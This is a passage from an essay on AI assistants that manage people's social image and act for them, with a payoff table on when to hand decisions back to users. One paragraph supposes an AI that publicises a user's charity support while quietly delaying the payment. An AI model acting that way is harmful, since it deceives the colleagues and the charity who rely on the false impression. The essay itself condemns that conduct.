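Social image needs separate treatment because one person's gain in reputation can be another's loss, as in Bénabou and colleagues' model. In their example, when giving costs €5, selfish people give only to look average, and they would have looked average anyway if nobody could see who gave. Their money still benefits someone else, but it would have been wasted if they had competed by buying expensive watches.

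The journalist Will Storr argues in *The Status Game* (2021) that much moral behaviour is a contest for status. He cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many living donors give a kidney to a relative, who would almost certainly know who the donor was. But if Storr is even partly right, an AI system that helped every user look more virtuous would mostly help them compete with each other.

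An AI system that helps people impress others might also make their behavior less informative. A handwritten letter impresses people because it takes time. Once a machine can produce a thoughtful message in a second, such a message is no longer good evidence of a thoughtful friend. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the machine raises its users' gaming ability. Observers can learn to discount what they see if it raises everyone's equally, but if only some people have the machine, observers can't tell whether a message reflects kindness or the machine's help.

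An AI system that served people's wish to look good without any limit would reward pretence. Suppose Ana wants her colleagues to think she is generous. The system could publicise her support for a charity while quietly delaying the payment on procedural grounds. She would gain the reputation and keep the money by misleading everyone who believed her. This is worse than Ana voting for the payment and hoping to lose, because the system would be actively maintaining the false impression.

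People have legitimate interests in how others see them, and an AI system can serve those interests without deceiving anyone. It can keep Ana's finances private, correct a false rumour that she stole from the charity, and decline requests on her behalf without making her look mean. It can also keep her out of situations where she would have to choose between her money and her reputation. The households that ticked the opt-out box in DellaVigna and colleagues' study seem to have wanted this. Helping her avoid being judged is different from helping her give a false impression, though the line isn't always sharp.

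### Deciding for people like Ana and Ida

The machine could serve outcomes alone, or it could add the act value to the outcome gain as if the person were acting herself. It could also hand the decision back. Setting image aside, these are the expected results for the person concerned, compared with keeping the money:

| What the machine does | Ana | Ida, if no act value survives delegation | Ida, if all of it survives |
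|---|---|---|---|
| Serves outcomes alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts both aims in full | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Hands the decision back | −0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Handing the decision back has a slightly negative value for Ana, because she sometimes votes yes by mistake when deciding alone. For Ida it is worth 0.73, however much of the act value would have survived delegation, because she is the one acting. Counting both aims would be better for her only if more than 91 per cent of the act value survived delegation. That is likely for a standing order she set up herself, and unlikely for a donation she hears about a month later.

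No single policy is best for both members. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods of training language models for treating people's preferences and the values behind them as uniform and unchanging. A machine that used one policy for the whole committee would make the same mistake.

Handing decisions back also takes time. If the machine brings Ida 200 small requests a year, it may save her too little time to be useful. It would make more sense to leave routine purchases to the machine, within limits she sets, such as a list of companies it must never buy from. For acts she values performing herself, such as voting, consoling a friend or choosing a charity, the machine can help her prepare and leave the act to her. The machine then doesn't need an exact estimate of $e$. It only needs evidence that $e$ is large enough to be worth a few minutes of her time.

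Ida can weigh both aims when the decision is hers. Ana may prefer never to face the decision, since refusing a charity is unpleasant even when she thinks it right. If the machine returns every charity request to her to respect her values, it will keep giving her decisions she may want to avoid. It could ask her once, in private, which decisions she wants to make herself.
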